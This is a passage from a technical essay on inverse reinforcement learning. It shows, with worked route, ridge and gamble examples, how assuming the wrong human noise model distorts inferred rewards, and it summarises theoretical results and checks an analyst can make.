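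Players also change as they gain experience. *A Statistical View of Learning in the Centipede Game* (2010) reanalyzed McKelvey and Palfrey's data from the first centipede experiment and found that play moved toward the equilibrium with repetition. The paper therefore lets the error distribution change over time. The models in the earlier sections keep β fixed, so they would treat a beginner's mistakes and an experienced player's as equally informative about what each wants.

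### Success on longer tasks

Success rates on tasks of different lengths may look like a simpler test, since the two noise models predict different rates of decline when an error ends the task. But other explanations can produce similar curves. Suppose people complete half of all 100-step tasks. The table shows what three models then predict for longer ones:

| Steps | Constant chance of a fatal slip | Trajectory-level noise | Mix of easy and hard tasks |
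|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| 400 | 6% | 20% | 33% |
| 800 | 0.4% | 11% | 22% |

In the last column, every task has a constant chance of a fatal slip at each step, but the chance differs between tasks. People complete 90% of the easy 100-step tasks and 10% of the hard ones. At 800 steps, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, so the average success rate falls slowly even though slips are independent. Differences in skill between people would have the same effect.

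Error correction can even make success more common on longer tasks. Suppose the driver takes a wrong turn at 12% of junctions, each wrong turn adds 2 minutes, and a trip succeeds if it takes at most 60% longer than the best time. On the 10-minute route with twenty junctions, she can make up to three wrong turns and still succeed, which she does on 79% of trips. On a 50-minute route with a hundred junctions, she can make up to fifteen and succeeds on about 86% of trips, because the share of junctions where she turns wrong varies less from trip to trip when there are more junctions.

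The timing of failures would help distinguish these explanations. In a mix of easy and hard tasks, the hard ones fail first, so the risk of failing at the next step falls among the attempts still going. Under trajectory-level noise, if a slip is possible at every step and always loses the same amount of reward, that risk rises toward the end, as it did for the hiker on the ridge.

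## What a learner infers under the wrong noise assumption

A learner that assumes the wrong noise model can usually still fit the behavior it observes by adjusting the inferred reward. If people take a route more often than the assumed noise predicts, the learner infers that they like something about the route. We can measure this error by generating behavior from one model and inferring the reward with the other.

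### Forks mistaken for preferences

Take the three equally good roads from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Trajectory-level travelers use each road a third of the time, so two thirds of them start on the shared stretch. A learner that assumes action-level noise compares the two first moves and finds odds of 2 to 1. It explains them by making the separate road worse than the others by

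(log 2) / β ≈ 0.69 / β.

With β = 1 per minute, the learner infers 42 seconds of inconvenience that does not exist. If one branch of the first fork leads to ten two-way splits in a row, and people use all 1,025 routes equally, the odds at A are 1,024 to 1 in favor of that branch, and the error grows to (log 1,024)/β, or about 6.9/β.

A learner that assumes trajectory-level noise makes an error of the same size in the other direction when the travelers' noise is action-level. Half of these travelers take the separate road, and a quarter take each of the other two. The learner compares complete roads, so it rates the separate road 0.69/β too high, or 6.9/β too high with the ten splits.

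Errors like these can reverse a ranking. In the example of the 11-minute bypass and the eight 10-minute routes through the old town, action-level drivers with β = 1 use the bypass on 26.9% of trips and each town route on 9.1%. A trajectory-level learner infers that the bypass is 1.08 minutes better than a town route, when it is 1 minute worse. If travel time is the only feature in its reward, the learner can fit these trips only by inferring that drivers prefer longer trips.

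An action-level learner can also get the ranking wrong. Suppose the bypass takes 9 minutes, so it is the best route. Trajectory-level drivers still go through the town on 75% of trips, because eight routes go through it. The learner infers that going through the town is 1.08 minutes better than taking the bypass, and a navigation system that used this reward would send everyone through the town, which is slower.

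### Prizes that seem too small

Someone who averages over chance and has β = 1 takes the gamble for +10 on 31% of occasions. Suppose a trajectory-level learner knows that she wins one time in ten and otherwise loses 2, but has to infer the prize. The sure option has a weight of 1, so the gamble's weight must equal the odds of gambling:

0.1 × exp(prize) + 0.9 × exp(−2) = 0.31 / 0.69.

The solution is a prize of about 1.2. The learner's model assumes that people seek risk, so it can explain her reluctance only by inferring a small prize.

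If the learner knew the prize and had to infer the loss, no loss would be large enough to explain her choices, because the model predicts that she will gamble 99.95% of the time even if losing is infinitely bad. A maximum causal entropy learner would make the opposite mistake with a person who followed trajectory-level noise. She would gamble almost every time, and the learner would infer a prize of 95.

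A trajectory-level learner makes a similar error about the driver. If she averages over the trains, the learner infers that she dislikes the ring road itself, by the equivalent of 1.8 minutes of extra travel time.

### Why β doesn't carry over

In the town laid out like a tree, let z = 0.3, so that the penalty per street, βc, is 1.20. A walker takes the street toward the goal with probability 0.85 under action-level noise and 0.76 under trajectory-level noise, so the same β corresponds to a different error rate in each model.

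An action-level learner given the trajectory-level walker's behavior infers a penalty of 0.94, which is 22% too low. A trajectory-level learner given the action-level walker's behavior infers 1.37, which is 14% too high. These are errors in β if the analyst knows the cost of a street, or errors in the cost if the analyst has fixed β.

If an analyst fitted the penalty of 0.94 with action-level noise and then used it in a trajectory-level model of the same walker, the model would give no predictions, because the sum over paths diverges for penalties below 1.04. A trajectory-level learner also can't infer a penalty below 1.04, so it infers 1.04 for an action-level walker whose true penalty is 0.4.

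The error can also grow with the length of the task. Suppose hikers with β = 1 per hour cross ridges of different lengths, and a fall always costs them 4.6 hours. The learner knows β, watches many crossings and infers the cost of a fall:

| Steps on the ridge | Action-level learner, trajectory-level hikers | Trajectory-level learner, action-level hikers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.7 hours lost | 4.5 hours lost |
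| 100 | 5.0 hours lost | 4.1 hours lost |
| 1,000 | 6.4 hours lost | 3.1 hours gained |

Hikers with trajectory-level noise slip less often per step on a longer ridge. They slip about once every 150 steps on a 100-step ridge and about once every 600 steps on a 1,000-step ridge. A learner that assumes action-level noise infers from this that falling is worse on the longer ridge.

On the longest ridge, the trajectory-level learner wrongly infers that hikers want to fall. Action-level hikers fall about 22,000 times for every time they cross. The learner divides these falls among 1,000 possible places, but a fall at any given place is still about 22 times as common as a crossing, so the learner assigns it a higher reward.

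### What the theorems guarantee

Skalse and Abate ask when a learner with the wrong model can still reach the right conclusions. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward that would produce exactly the observed policy if its model were correct. They check whether this reward must have the same optimal policies as the true reward, or must rank all policies the same way. Their theorems cover action-level noise and the maximum causal entropy model, which matches trajectory-level noise when each action has a certain outcome and rewards are not discounted.

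Both models leave the same two kinds of ambiguity in the reward, Skalse and Abate prove, even when the learner assumes the correct one. One is *potential shaping*, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ assigns any number to each state. For example, the learner can add a bonus for reaching the church if it subtracts the same amount for leaving. The other kind of ambiguity is how an action's reward varies with its chance outcomes. A learner can't tell whether the ring road costs the driver 11 minutes on good days and 21 on bad ones, or 13 minutes every day, because the average is the same. Neither ambiguity changes the ranking of policies in the environment where the learner watched her.

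An action-level learner with the wrong β is still sure to recover the ranking of policies, but only if people follow action-level noise. Likewise, a maximum causal entropy learner with the wrong noise parameter is sure to recover the ranking only if people follow the maximum causal entropy model.

Finding only the optimal policy is easier. An action-level learner succeeds whenever people take every action with nonzero probability and their most common actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones. People who follow the maximum causal entropy model can violate this condition, as the drivers did when most of them went through the old town instead of taking the 9-minute bypass.

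The opposite swap can also fail. Skalse and Abate give no simple condition for the maximum causal entropy learner, but they prove that tolerance is mutual between models that can produce the same set of policies. Both models here can produce any policy that gives every action some probability, given a suitable reward. So if maximum causal entropy behavior can mislead an action-level learner about the optimal policy, action-level behavior can also mislead a maximum causal entropy learner, as in the 11-minute bypass example.

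### People who allow for their mistakes

Self-aware action-level noise also violates the condition for finding the optimal policy, because people who expect to make mistakes may avoid the route that would be best if they made none. Skalse and Abate use a similar idea to justify the maximum causal entropy model. In their example, a traveler can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several changes, where she might miss a connection. They suggest that the entropy bonus roughly captures why she might choose the direct train.

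If the missed connections are her own mistakes, the bonus has the opposite effect, because it favors routes with more choices. Suppose the direct train takes 31 minutes and the other route takes 30, with two changes at which a mistake costs 20 minutes. With β = 0.1 per minute, the models predict:

| Noise model | Chance of taking the route with changes |
|---|---|
| Action-level | 52% |
| Self-aware action-level | 41% |
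| Maximum causal entropy | 59% |

If the traveler is in fact self-aware, a maximum causal entropy learner infers that she values the direct train 7.3 minutes more than its travel time explains. An action-level learner infers 4.8 minutes. A machine that never misses a connection should take the faster route for her, but it would take the direct train if it used either learner's estimate.

### How large the errors can be

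Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. One reason is that opposite rewards can produce almost the same behavior when both are weak. Suppose a driver with β = 1 counts each minute of driving as a loss of only 0.001. At the church, where one road is 2 minutes faster, she takes the faster road 50.05% of the time. If she slightly enjoyed driving and counted each minute as a gain of 0.001, she would take it 49.95% of the time. A tiny error in the noise model could therefore reverse the inferred preference.

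The longer paper by Skalse and Abate proves that in every model where behavior changes continuously with the reward, a small modeling error can cause a large error in the inferred reward. But they acknowledge that the proof relies on rewards close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. The result doesn't mean that small modeling errors usually have this effect.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct a worst case, in which a slight bias at exactly the recorded actions leads to a very large error. But they prove that under certain conditions the error in the reward's parameters, θ, has a limit:

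expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence.

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real action probabilities to the assumed ones, averaged over the states people visit. The constant c comes from the main condition, *strong log-concavity*, which requires the log probability of every action to curve downwards by at least a fixed amount as the parameters change. In the paper's tests with simulated biases and human demonstrations, small differences in behavior did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

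These results don't show what happens when a learner confuses action-level with trajectory-level noise. Hong and colleagues treat the soft-value model as equivalent to Boltzmann rationality, and the biases they analyze in detail are false beliefs about the environment and the wrong discount factor. Their bound may not apply to this confusion, because it requires both models to be log-concave. As Ziebart and colleagues noted, fitting action-level noise is not a convex problem, so that model can violate the condition.

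Skalse and Abate also object to measuring the error by the distance between parameters. Doubling a reward can change its parameters a lot without changing which policy is best, while a weak reward has parameters close to those of its exact opposite, which ranks policies in the reverse order. In the tree, a learner that gets only the scale of the penalty wrong still identifies the best street, so that error matters less than the one over the bypass, which reverses a choice.

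### When the error shows

With an unrestricted reward, the wrong noise model doesn't harm predictions of the same people in the same environment, as long as the analyst uses that model for both learning and prediction. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate note that for imitation it isn't fundamentally important whether the learned reward matches the person's real intentions. The match does matter when the aim is to find out what the person wants.

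The error can appear in the original environment when a machine uses the inferred reward to improve on the person's choices, as the navigation system did, and it also affects estimates of how much she would gain. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that under the soft-value model, an analyst can use the log of the observed policy as the reward and get the correct differences in value between policies. Suppose the driver takes the bridge on 70% of mornings and then goes straight on nine times in ten. Under this model, with β = 1 per minute, always taking the bridge and going straight on is worth 0.74 minutes more than always taking the ring road. An analyst who assumes action-level noise would estimate 0.85 minutes from the same record.

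The error is easier to see if the city closes one of the two roads beyond the shared stretch. Trajectory-level travelers then divide evenly between the two remaining routes. The action-level learner has inferred that people dislike the separate road, so it predicts that only a third of them will take it. In the example with ten splits, if the city closed all but one of the routes beyond the first fork, travelers would again divide evenly, but the learner would predict that about one in a thousand takes the separate road.

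A learner that assumes action-level noise can make a similar error when the task gets longer. After watching hikers with trajectory-level noise on a 100-step ridge, it would predict that 0.1% of them cross a 1,000-step ridge, when 9% do.

A trajectory-level learner can make large errors when risks change. Suppose the chance of winning the gamble rises from one in ten to one in two. The gamble is now worth 4 on average, but the learner estimates the prize at 1.2, so it calculates an average loss of 0.4. A machine using this estimate to act for the person would turn down the gamble.

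A learned reward can fail to transfer even when the noise model is correct. If trains start holding the driver up on half of all mornings, the ring road takes 16 minutes on average. A learner that had inferred a fixed time of 13 minutes would keep using that figure, even though its reward fitted her earlier behavior perfectly.

The ambiguity from potential shaping matters when the discount factor changes. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the learner's reward includes a bonus of 90 for reaching the church and a penalty of 100 for leaving it one step later. These cancel, because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If someone uses this reward with γ = 0.95, the bridge route appears 5 minutes worse than it is. Skalse and Abate prove that neither noise model can guarantee the right optimal policy once the transition probabilities change, or once the discount factor changes in a task where actions affect what happens next.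 This holds however small the change is, because the bonuses and penalties that cancel can be arbitrarily large.

The guarantee can fail even without any change if people don't discount exponentially. Skalse and Abate find that such people's behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the correct optimal policy.

### Checks an analyst can make

An analyst should fit β with the same noise model and step length they will use for prediction. In a game with known points, the analyst can hold the reward fixed and fit β alone. When the reward is unknown, the analyst can infer only the product of β and the reward from the choices, and that product is hard to compare between studies that assume different noise models.

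The most useful new data come from environments where the models' predictions differ. One test is to add or remove forks without changing the best travel time. The reward is fitted in one layout, then held fixed along with β while the models are compared by the probability they assign to people's choices in the other layout. In the example with the closed road, the action-level learner's predictions have an average log probability of −0.75 per trip, compared with −0.69 for the correct model, so about 50 trips would favor the correct model by 20 to 1. People should also have time to notice the change, or habits from the old layout could be mistaken for evidence about noise.

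A second test is to vary the length of the task and fit each length separately. If the inferred penalty for a fall rises from 5.0 to 6.4 hours as the ridge gets longer, but the fall is no worse, the noise model is probably wrong. Differences between people can produce similar trends, so observing the same people at several lengths helps. The analyst can also include routes where mistakes are likely but the best travel time is unchanged. People who avoid these routes are probably allowing for their own errors, and neither Q* nor soft values describe that well.

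When outcomes are random, the maximum causal entropy model is a better default than trajectory-level noise. But it still gives extra probability to places with many forks, so the tests with different layouts are still necessary.

If several models fit equally well but imply different rewards, the analyst can ask people to compare options. Gleave and Toyer point out that comparisons can resolve ambiguities that demonstrations leave open, though answering takes people more mental effort. For example, the analyst could ask drivers to choose between the 11-minute bypass and one particular 10-minute route through the old town. This is a single choice between two complete routes with certain outcomes, so action-level and trajectory-level noise give the answer the same likelihood.
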